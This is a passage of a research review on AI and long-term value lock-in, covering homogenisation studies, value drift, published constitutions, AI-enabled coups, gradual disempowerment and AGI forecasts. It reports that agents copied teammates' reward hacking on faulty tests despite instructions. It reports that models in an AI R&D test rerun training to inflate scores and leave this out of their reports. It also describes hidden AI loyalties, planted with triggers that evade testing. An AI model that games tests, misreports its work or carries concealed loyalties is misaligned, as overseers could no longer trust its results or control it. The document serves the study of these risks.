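Experiments can more directly test one half of the loop, the influence of AI on people. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) provides the best overall estimate, combining 61 results from 19 studies of creative work. On average, using AI made different people's work slightly more alike, especially when the task left little room for variation. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.334). If similarity scores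 follow a bell curve, a random score for AI-assisted work would be higher than one for unassisted work about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

The loss of variety also depends on how many people use the same system. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, asked people to invent scientific hypotheses and write very short stories, alone or with AI. One task was to explain why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People working alone suggested a passing cloud, aliens draining the stars' energy, and an artist erasing an illusion. Three sample answers from the AI all involved drifting dark matter or something similar. AI generally improved the quality of the work but made it less varied.

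Nguyen and colleagues measure variety by comparing random pairs of works. If a fraction *x* of people use AI, both works in a pair are AI-assisted with probability *x*². Suppose, for illustration, that two AI-assisted works differ 30% less than two unassisted ones, and that a mixed pair differs as much as an unassisted pair. Variety, as a fraction of its level without AI, is then 1 − 0.3*x*², so it falls by only 7.5% when half of people use AI but by 30% when everyone does. Such a loss could be easy to miss until almost everyone uses the same system. Nguyen and colleagues found that the loss was smaller when the AI drew on a mixture of models and people worked with it in finer steps.

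Using several companies' models would help less if they all pushed people in the same direction. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found signs that they do. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about their political opinions, then received a version by Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT to edit until it reflected their views. They changed it only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. Readers who did not know which was which then rated both versions.

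Ratings of the AI-assisted paragraphs were more alike on 22 of 29 measures, such as how confident the writer seemed. No two models shifted any rating significantly in opposite directions. But these ratings describe how writers come across, not what they believe. AI also made the writers' opinions seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale.

Other studies have found as much variety with AI as without it, or more. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, asked more than 800 people to think of unusual uses for objects such as a tyre. Before answering, they saw examples from earlier participants, from ChatGPT or from both. Each person's ideas became examples for later participants, which created a small feedback loop, although the AI did not learn from it. Groups that saw many AI ideas produced more varied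 ideas than groups that saw none, and their variety grew faster.

AI agents can also differ from one another when they do a whole job themselves. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents to study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human research teams had already studied. Over twenty runs, OpenAI's Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams. Anthropic's Claude Code ran nearly three times as many analyses as Codex.

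The way people use AI may explain part of the disagreement. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) attributes the loss of variety in one well-known experiment to a design that aimed only to improve each person's work. It also cites two findings that suggest the loss can continue after the help ends or occur outside the laboratory. People who had received strategic coaching from AI produced less varied work as a group after the coaching stopped. College admissions essays used more varied words after ChatGPT's release, but their themes became less distinctive.

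None of these experiments measured a lasting change in what people believe. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. A single open argument with a chatbot moved another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

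The hidden campaign had few chances to work, since 40% of its targets never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that its effect grew over time. This counts against the idea that chatbots are already drawing their users steadily towards one set of views. However, Velez and colleagues tested deliberate persuasion on one policy, whereas the loop Qiu and colleagues describe would affect many topics at once, unintentionally.

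### How firmly models hold their values

For AI systems to carry values into the future, those values have to survive further training. After a model has learned from a huge body of text, developers usually train it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then to give answers that people or other models rate highly (preference training). *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the values that models expressed on topics such as immigration across these two stages. The example answers largely set the values, and preference training on a standard dataset barely changed them.

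However, the choice of examples mattered a great deal. Models trained on WildChat conversations were more neutral than models trained on the Alpaca dataset, probably because the WildChat answers came from a model that tended to avoid taking sides. So values can persist through one later stage of training, but developers can instill different values by changing the examples. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, claim that developers could already train models to share the values of a Silicon Valley optimist, a devout traditionalist or an official in a one-party state. They offer no experiment to support this, but it fits the results of *Value Drifts*.

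Instructions can also change a model's conclusions without retraining. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results supporting a hypothesis about immigration, the share of runs that endorsed it rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed. But telling the agents they held anti-immigration views changed their choice of methods, not their overall conclusions.

*The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that models will suddenly become harder to steer as they grow more capable and more aware of their situation. It proposes measuring how much retraining it takes to reverse a trained refusal, and how much general ability the model loses in the process. In its own experiments, models' behaviour settled rapidly rather than steadily, which fits the prediction, while the side effects on general ability varied with model size. Even if more capable models do become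 harder to steer, a developer could discard one and train another, so the difficulty would matter for the long run only if people wanted to keep the model or could no longer replace it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Majority voting among AI systems, a proposed defence against drift, works well only if the voters make mistakes independently. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether one kind of misbehaviour, reward hacking, spreads between AI systems. The study comprised 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, and Vaid preregistered the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

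Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if its code passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test required. The table combines results from several experiments with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

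| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| The problem, and a statement that the system accepts code that passes the tests | 44% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The AI reviewer in the last row rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents who then saw one also cheated. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's unlabelled cheat, but only 12 of 80 did if an honest agent had also posted a warning. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

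Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated and 64 others were always honest. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three rounds, the overall share of cheats was 30% when the honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings. The difference between agents with and without a cheating neighbour does not prove on its own that cheating spread, because apart from the planted cheater, agents were not assigned to cheat at random. Vaid's experiments that controlled what each agent saw are stronger evidence.

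Suppose five agents decide by majority vote, and each has a 7% chance of cheating. If they work separately, a majority will cheat about 0.3% of the time. Now suppose one agent goes first and the other four see its accepted work. If it cheats, each of the others has a 94% chance of cheating, so a majority almost certainly will. The vote then fails about 7% of the time, more than twenty times as often, so the extra voters provide almost no protection.

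An institution could prevent this kind of copying by keeping its voters apart, though copies of one model might still share the same flaws. Another of Vaid's results is encouraging for the proposal to restart AI systems from a tested state. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no earlier work. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

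The results may not apply to all models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, no agent cheated on a second problem. The models' training also stayed fixed throughout, so Vaid measured how behaviour changes with what an agent has just read, not a lasting change in its values. But anyone who relies on voting or mutual supervision to preserve values would have to show that errors do not spread in this way.

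### Published constitutions and specifications

Some developers now write down the values they want their models to have. The legal publication Lawfare counts only Anthropic and OpenAI as publishing stand-alone documents of this kind for use in training, and excludes Meta's acceptable-use policy and the instructions xAI gives its models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic (2026) calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude, but warns that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to that vision. The document is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to *Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode with one of the company's researchers (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). It explains at length what honesty is and why it matters, rather than simply ordering Claude to be honest.

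These documents have changed quickly. As *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes, the January 2026 constitution replaced a much shorter one from 2023, which drew its principles from sources such as the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and released several revisions in 2025.

In *The importance of AI character*, an essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue that choices about AI character are among the most important that people now make. By character they mean the stable dispositions that shape what an AI does in ethically significant situations, such as how honest or obedient it is. One of their examples is the attempted Soviet coup of 1991, which collapsed after the commanders of a special forces unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was sheltering. If AI systems did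 soldiers' jobs, the outcome of a coup might depend on what their developers had trained them to refuse.

MacAskill and Davidson take seriously the objection that competition will override developers' choices about how their AIs behave. Customers may prefer whichever model does what they ask, and armies may insist on one that never refuses. The two reply that competition leaves developers some freedom, since Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ meaningfully. There is also little commercial pressure on how an AI behaves in a constitutional crisis, because such crises are rare.

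MacAskill and Davidson also expect early choices to influence later ones. People who get used to AI with ethical commitments might be horrified by a model that helped with anything as long as it was legal, while people who get used to an obedient tool might see nothing wrong with it. Companies would then build what people had come to expect. Each generation of models will also help to develop the next. But they think most of the expected impact of AI character will come before superintelligence, and say only that today's work could possibly affect what superintelligence is like.

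The same facts can also be read as showing that the values of AI systems are still easy to change. Anthropic replaced its constitution within three years, competing models behave differently, and a new set of training examples can give a model new values. If this reading is right, the particular values of a 2026 model are unlikely to last. That is evidence against lock-in having already begun, but much weaker evidence against the present being influential, because people can only influence values that can still change.

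Today's choices would matter in the very long run, though, only if values later became fixed in a form that depended on earlier versions. If each revision of a constitution kept 80% of the influence of the version before it, only 11% of the first version's influence would remain after ten revisions. MacAskill and Davidson suggest several ways early choices could keep their influence, but do not measure how much would survive.

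### From months to millions of years

WildChat covers a year, the basic income experiment lasted eight weeks, and most of Vaid's agents worked on one or two problems. Studies this short cannot show whether an effect is permanent or fades slowly. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably to some and in a balanced way to others. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was 0.101, about 60% as large. At that rate, the effect would halve roughly every four weeks. If it faded a thousand times more slowly, an eight-week study would detect almost no fading, but the effect would still halve about every 80 years and be negligible after 2,000 years.

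Studies that followed people for longer would still not test the main claim. The engineering arguments assume that someone will deliberately use AI to stop values from changing, which ordinary chatbot users are not trying to do. Lock-in also does not require people to think alike, since a ruler could impose fixed values on a society with many different opinions. Agreement alone would not produce lock-in either, because people who all agree could still change their minds.

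Experiments on the proposed preservation methods would be more informative. Researchers could test whether a model's goals survive years of learning, whether restarting it removes any drift, and whether groups of agents correct one another's errors or copy them. Vaid's experiment with fresh agents is an early example, although each agent could take at most 20 actions, such as reading a file or running a test, before its session ended.

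## Scenarios and forecasts of who will control advanced AI, and when

No experiment can show who will control AI systems far more capable than today's, so people who study the question write scenarios, and some assign personal probabilities to them. A scenario can show which steps an outcome depends on, but it is poor evidence of how likely the outcome is. Adding events to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less probable, because more things have to happen. No one has a track record of forecasting events that have never happened, so the main way to judge a personal probability is to look at how its author arrived at it.

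Who controls advanced AI matters for lock-in because an AI that faithfully preserves values will preserve whichever ones its controllers give it. If only a handful of people are in control, the very long-term future could depend on their personal character.

### Why AI could concentrate power

Rulers need the help of soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this need spreads power through society. During the 1991 Soviet coup attempt, for example, commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament building, where Yeltsin was. If AI systems could do all these jobs, a ruler who controlled them would no longer need anyone's consent.

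Large undertakings would need fewer people too. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, according to Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, an article for 80,000 Hours. Anyone who runs something that big has to pay the workers and convince them that the work is at least acceptable, but someone with a large AI workforce would not have to. Automation would also move income from workers to the much smaller group of people who own machines and software.

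Another reason Hadshar gives is that the first developer to automate AI research might pull far ahead of the rest. Suppose two developers improve at the same rate, with one six months behind the other. If capability doubles every year on some suitable scale, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, as it might in an intelligence explosion, the same six months make the leader 64 times as capable. The gap closes when progress levels off, since the follower reaches the same level six months later. The leader would have to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting one before then.

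Experts disagree about whether even a large lead in AI would be decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the fear that a country with much better AI could find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines, or build a missile defence that nothing could get through. The political scientist James Fearon replies that rivals could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to steal the leader's advances quickly.

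A few companies already dominate AI hardware. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A government that gained control of a few firms could therefore control most of the world's AI, but the firms depend on one another and are based in different countries, so each may be able to obstruct the others.

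### AI-enabled coups

Political scientists often model a coup as a coordination problem. A soldier who joins the losing side may go to prison or be shot, so each one tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters succeed if enough soldiers expect them to. A forum post that shares Hadshar's title, *Extreme power concentration*, points out that plotters with loyal AI systems would not need to persuade soldiers. It adds that democracies prevent coups through professional norms, respect for legitimate authority and giving many people the power to block a decision, all of which work only if a plotter needs many people.

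Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as strategic planning, weapons development and cyber attack. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to use it for a coup.

A head of state might insist that military AI obey their commands first, even if that is illegal. Generals would have good reasons to resist, but fear of falling behind a rival country could lead them to deploy such systems hastily. AI could also help a leader take over gradually by making it easier to monitor and censor opponents and spread propaganda on a large scale. After a coup, the new ruler could use AI to replace striking workers and eventually the coup's own supporters.

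The loyalty might also be secret. An AI could behave as a loyal public servant in every test while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI companies are the greatest danger here, because companies increasingly use AI to build the next AI. A chief executive who had replaced most of the staff with AI could tell one generation of systems to plant a hidden loyalty in the next, and no other human would have to know. Testing might miss this loyalty, because the plotter needs only one trigger that the testers fail to think of. People who want AI to preserve a constitution worry about the same problem with testing.

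Someone could also gain power by having AI that nobody else can use. Companies already run some models internally without releasing them. If the best private systems became far better than the public ones, a few officials or executives would have strategic advice and technical abilities that no opponent could match. They could use these to strengthen their position until they were able to take power.

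Hadshar says that mature democracies almost never have coups, but how reassuring that is depends on why. If coups are rare because many people can refuse an illegal order, the record is little guide to what would happen after AI replaced those people. It would be more reassuring if coups are rare because of something AI would leave in place, such as citizens' attachment to elections or the ability of several rival agencies to watch one another. It is hard to tell from history which explanation is right, because the democracies that have avoided coups have had all of these protections at once.

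A coup in one country would still fall far short of control of the whole future. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a forum post introducing the report, suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the country that leads in AI and expand from there. Hadshar is more cautious, and notes that no institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions. Moving from control of one country to control of the world therefore needs a separate argument, which depends largely on how far ahead the leading country is in AI.

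Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards that would mostly have to be in place before the dangerous systems are. AI companies could check their models for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several outside bodies. Governments could set rules for their own use of AI and buy it from several independent suppliers. If these safeguards would work, people can affect who ends up in control by acting before armies and ministries come to depend on AI, but may not be able to afterwards.

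### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar also describes routes that involve no seizure of power. In an invented scenario, a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The US government, fearing China, puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives, and Apex gets three of its nine seats. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. The president tries to block a merger between Apex and a rival, but fails after the council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict that blocking it would be disastrous. By 2035 Apex's systems write most of the council's plans, evaluate the options and filter what its members read. Elections still take place, but a few executives make the important decisions.

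The scenario requires a long series of events, so its probability as written is close to zero, but it is useful for showing how two kinds of pressure could combine. One is wealth. A developer with a monopoly on advanced AI might grow so much faster than everyone else that it ended up with nearly everything. A country that started with a quarter of the world economy and grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 3% would account for 99% of the world economy after about 25 years. A company that started with 1% would need about 40 years at the same rates. Rivals could use that time to copy the technology, tax the profits or threaten war, which is one reason Hadshar considers this route speculative. A leader might shorten the process by claiming resources in space first.

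The other pressure is control of information. People might rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them, or events might move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. The evidence on how well AI can persuade is mixed. The forum post cites a UK government study in which AI models were more persuasive than expert campaigners in ordinary conversations. But in the basic income experiment in the previous section, eight weeks of hidden persuasion barely changed anyone's opinion. Hadshar says that this is the least studied part of the argument and that control of information probably could not lead to extreme concentration of power on its own.

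Power may also stay spread out. Hadshar notes that automated research might speed up AI progress only slightly, so that no developer gets far ahead. Competition could give everyone access to good AI. Most of today's powerful people would lose out if one group took over, so they have a strong motive to prevent it. A would-be ruler who suspected that an AI system had goals of its own might not risk relying on it. The experts Hadshar spoke to disagreed about which route to concentrated power to worry about most.

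### Gradual disempowerment

In the scenarios above, somebody ends up in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that might leave no human in charge, without anyone planning it or any AI systems conspiring.

People influence their societies deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also simply by being needed. A state funded by taxes on wages has a selfish reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they could not run without people. As AI becomes the better or cheaper choice for work, decisions, art and companionship, this reason to serve people will weaken.

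Each step could make sense to whoever took it. A company that kept human managers might lose customers to one with faster and cheaper AI managers, and a government that insisted on human officials might fall behind its rivals. The effects would also spread from one area to another. If voters tried to protect jobs by law, for example, companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of those profits on lobbying and advertising, and if they succeeded, they would have even more to spend next time. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could lose its influence with practically no way to regain it, and they count this as an existential catastrophe.

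States that live on oil money are the nearest existing comparison, because they too can do without most of their citizens' taxes. According to the forum post, such states usually have a poor political record. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Perhaps the outcome depends on the institutions a country has when its money starts to come from elsewhere. That would be a reason to think choices made before automation have unusual influence.

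The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that people will be unable to coordinate for a long time, even as they watch the process happen. Voters who were losing their jobs would still have their votes for some years, and could use them to demand a share of AI companies or limits on what AI may decide. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the same economic pressure would also act on politics and culture. But if competitive pressure is so strong that it forces an outcome whatever anyone does, the people alive at the time have little influence over that outcome, even if it is permanent. The process supports the claim that the present is unusually influential only if it is easier to stop early and becomes hard to stop later.

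### An estimate of 23%

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, nonplus (2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that someone solves the alignment problem.

Anyone who is unsure of those assumptions should lower the figure. For example, someone who gives superintelligence this century an 80% chance, and solved alignment a 60% chance if it comes, would end up with

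0.8 × 0.6 × 0.23 ≈ 11%

This leaves out futures in which alignment is only partly solved and a small group takes over anyway, and those in which misaligned AI takes control from everyone.

The post divides the 23% among several routes, with most of it going to routes that involve a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI; in the other, the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of a company add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total.

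Company leaders get the smaller share because their own governments could stop them. A government could notice that a company was becoming too powerful and take it to court, seize its computers or arrest its executives. A head of government has no higher authority to overcome, only courts, legislators and officials who may or may not resist. On this view, an alliance between a head of government and a company is especially dangerous because the person who should restrain the company is now its partner.

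The 8% estimate therefore depends on governments understanding what AI companies are doing and remaining willing to act. But Hadshar warns that more oversight of AI companies might make it harder for an executive to seize power and easier for an official. Someone who trusted the estimate would want several independent bodies to share the oversight.

These numbers, nonplus explains, combine gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. The post gives wide ranges. Breaking a judgement into parts can make it more consistent, and it shows readers where they disagree. But it doesn't add data, and small changes in the parts can greatly change the result. Suppose a takeover requires five things to go the plotter's way. If each has a 60% chance given that the earlier ones did, the takeover has an 8% chance. At 70% each the chance is 17%, and at 80% it is 33%. Few people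 could tell by intuition whether such a political event has a 60% or an 80% chance.

The number is best treated as a careful summary of one informed person's beliefs. Forethought also published the report on AI-enabled coups, so the agreement between the two works is weaker evidence than it would be if they came from separate groups. The ranking of the routes is probably more reliable than the total because anyone can check the reason for it, which is that companies have governments above them and governments do not.

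### When AI might match human experts

The date AGI arrives matters because nobody can use it to fix values in place before then. The table lists some well-known forecasts, which predict different events as well as different dates.

| Who made the forecast | Event | Date | How they produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI experts | AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks | 50% chance by 2047 | Combined survey answers, 2023 |
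| The same survey | Machines could take over every occupation | 50% chance by 2116 | Combined survey answers, 2023 |
| Metaculus users | Someone announces the first general AI | mid-2030 | Median of users' forecasts, February 2025 |
| Several heads of AI companies | AGI | within a few years | Personal judgement |

The two survey dates are nearly 70 years apart, although a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job. Katja Grace and her colleagues, who ran the survey, found that the answers depended heavily on whether they asked about tasks or occupations, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The survey is also old for this field. Rendall and colleagues write that estimates have fallen quickly in recent years and that many people now expect AGI within a decade.

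Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives recent forecasts more weight in its median than old ones. Its question about general AI defines the term by a set of tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell the system from a human. An AI could pass every test without being able to run an army or a laboratory, so the forecast is for an easier milestone than the one that matters for lock-in.

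Hadshar reports that several chief executives of AI companies expect AGI in the next few years, while others think AI will not automate all human tasks until much later than 2047. Rendall and colleagues mention a few writers who say AGI has already arrived. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as AGI. AI could match the best lawyers and engineers and still leave builders and nurses in work for another ten years, so two people who expected the same progress could give dates ten years apart.

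### Whether AI can speed up its own development

The quickest forecasts assume that AI will take over AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue for this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* by comparing growth in human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the total thinking done by AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast, as developers buy more chips, train models more efficiently and get more out of each model after training.

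Suppose AI now contributes 1% as much research effort as humans do, and its contribution grows tenfold each year. Few people would notice it in the first year, but it would equal the human contribution after two years and be about a hundred times as large after four. This calculation assumes that AI and human effort are interchangeable, which they may not be. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years is likely, though they expect much less acceleration in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

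In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a direct test of whether AI can do the inventive part of AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new technique for improving a language model after its initial training. The group compared their work with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper describing that method, and neither had internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours of processor time, worth thousands of dollars. They had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and decide what to try next.

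Neither model came close to matching the human method. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers accounted for how much it slowed training. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, despite noting in their own records that this would exaggerate their results. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

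Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had apparently memorised the human paper but still didn't fully match its results. So models have difficulty carrying out research ideas as well as coming up with them. However, the test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast, with recent models scoring far better than models from a year earlier would have.

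Other evidence is mixed. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for the evaluation group METR that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since about the summer, and gave AI's growing role in building its successors as the main reason (quoted in rahulxyz, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*). As the head of an AI company, Amodei can see evidence that outsiders cannot, but he also has an interest in how people regard its products.

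These findings are compatible because AI can speed up research a great deal without being able to do all of it. If AI does half of the work in almost no time and humans do the other half at their old speed, the job goes twice as fast. If AI does 90%, the job goes ten times as fast. The speed becomes unlimited only when no human work remains. As long as AI systems exaggerate their results, people will have to check them, which will limit the pace.

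### Institutions and the pace of change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI will transform society, but they expect the pace to depend more on human and organisational change than on improvements in AI itself. They contrast their position with technological determinism, which they define as the view that superintelligence will remove any obstacle between an ability and its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of their position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they compared AI with electricity and the internet.

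Kapoor and colleagues agree with MacAskill and Moorhouse that institutions are slow, but the two groups draw opposite conclusions. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a key meeting on a Covid vaccine in 2020, which US regulators held almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because the law requires them to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Kapoor and colleagues see delays like this as a reason to expect new inventions to change the world gradually. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about decisions that can't wait. They compare an intelligence explosion to a century of normal technological progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have less time to understand each new development and more pressure to act on it.

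The right conclusion may depend on who is using the AI. Hospitals, schools and most companies can't change until thousands of people learn new habits, and regulators often have to agree first. A company that uses its best AI to build better AI needs far fewer people's cooperation, and a government that fears a rival may waive its own rules. The institutional view is therefore a stronger objection to gradual disempowerment and to one company outgrowing the world economy than to a small group using exclusive access to powerful AI to seize power. Even that group would have to wait until the systems it needs to control are in place, since AI can't carry out a military coup until an army has deployed it.

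If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the case for a single decisive period is much weaker. Society would make the important choices about AI over many decades, one institution at a time, and could correct some mistakes before making the next choice. People in 2060 might have as much influence as people today, and would know more. This century could still be unusually influential, but there would be less reason to think the next ten years matter most. The slow pace would also give people time to build the resilience that Kapoor and colleagues call the most neglected defence.

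### Why eventual lock-in need not come soon

Some people reason that lock-in must happen sooner or later, because an open situation can become locked in but a locked-in one almost never opens up again. Even if this is correct, it doesn't follow that the decisive moment is near. If lock-in has the same probability *p* of happening in each year, the chance that it happens within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

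If the chance of lock-in is 0.1% per year, there is a 63% chance that it happens within 1,000 years but only about a 10% chance that it happens within a century.

| Chance per year | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Lock-in is almost certain eventually in every row, so believing that it will happen eventually is compatible with any of these rates and is no guide to whether it will happen this century. If the yearly chance falls quickly enough, for example because people get better at preventing lock-in, then even eventual lock-in is not guaranteed.

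A constant rate also gives no reason to think lock-in is more likely in one decade than another, except that earlier decades come first. Anyone who singles out the present has to argue that the rate is about to rise, which is why forecasts of AI matter. Suppose the chance of lock-in is 2% a year during a 30-year transition to advanced AI. The total chance over the transition is then about 45%, with about 18% in the first ten years. If institutions instead stretch the transition over 150 years and the chance is 0.4% a year, the total is still about 45%, but only 4% falls in the first ten years. In the slower transition, a donor who waited a decade before spending would face less than a quarter as much risk of being too late.

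## Theories on which early choices would fade or persist

Even if a small group gained control of advanced AI, its choices would matter in the distant future only if nothing later undid them. Whether they would last depends on how societies change over very long periods. On some theories, every starting point leads to the same outcome, while on others, the first division of resources could last as long as civilisation.

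### The washing-out objection

In his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill says that one of the most common objections to trying to make the future better is that the effects will wash out over time. People who raise this objection often make an exception for extinction.

The strongest version of the objection assumes only that every social order has a real chance of giving way to another, so it does not depend on history. Suppose the world is always either a federation or an empire. In each century, a federation has a 10% chance of becoming an empire, and an empire has a 5% chance of becoming a federation. Founding a federation rather than an empire today makes a large difference at first, but the difference shrinks by 15% a century. About 20% of it remains after 1,000 years and 0.03% after 5,000. In the long run, the world is a federation a third of the time, whatever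 the founders chose.

The table shows how the result depends on these invented rates.

| Chance of change in each century | Chance of a federation in a million years, starting from a federation | The same, starting from an empire |
|---|---|---|
| Federation to empire 10%, empire to federation 5% | 33% | 33% |
| Federation to empire 0%, empire to federation 5% | 100% | 100% |
| One in 100,000 in either direction | 91% | 9% |

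The founders' choice makes no lasting difference in the top row, where nothing ever settles, or in the middle row, where everything settles in the same place. The choice matters in the bottom row because both orders are very hard to leave. A defender of lock-in therefore has to show that at least two different outcomes would be stable and that people today can affect which one comes about.

An effect that fades can still be large. If it halves every 10,000 years, it adds up to the equivalent of about 14,400 years at full strength, which is longer than recorded history. But that is only 0.0014% of what a permanent effect would add up to over a billion years.

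### Lasting effects that nobody can predict or judge

Some effects last without giving anyone influence. If you stop a stranger to ask for directions, she may get home a few minutes later and conceive a different child. After enough generations, everyone alive may be someone who would not otherwise have existed. This effect lasts as long as humanity does, but there is no reason to expect these people to be better or worse off than those who would have lived instead.

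In other cases people can foresee an effect but cannot tell whether it is good. A treaty that AI systems enforced for a million years might prevent wars, but it might also protect tyrants from their neighbours. If the treaty is equally likely to add or remove 10 units of value, its expected value is zero. With a 60% chance of the good result, its expected value is +2, so even slightly reliable judgement would be useful. The harder problem, which philosophers call cluelessness, arises when someone cannot justify any particular probability, including 50%.

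Better engineering could address the claim that effects vanish, but not these other two versions of the objection, because even a perfectly stable constitution would not help its drafters know what to write in it.

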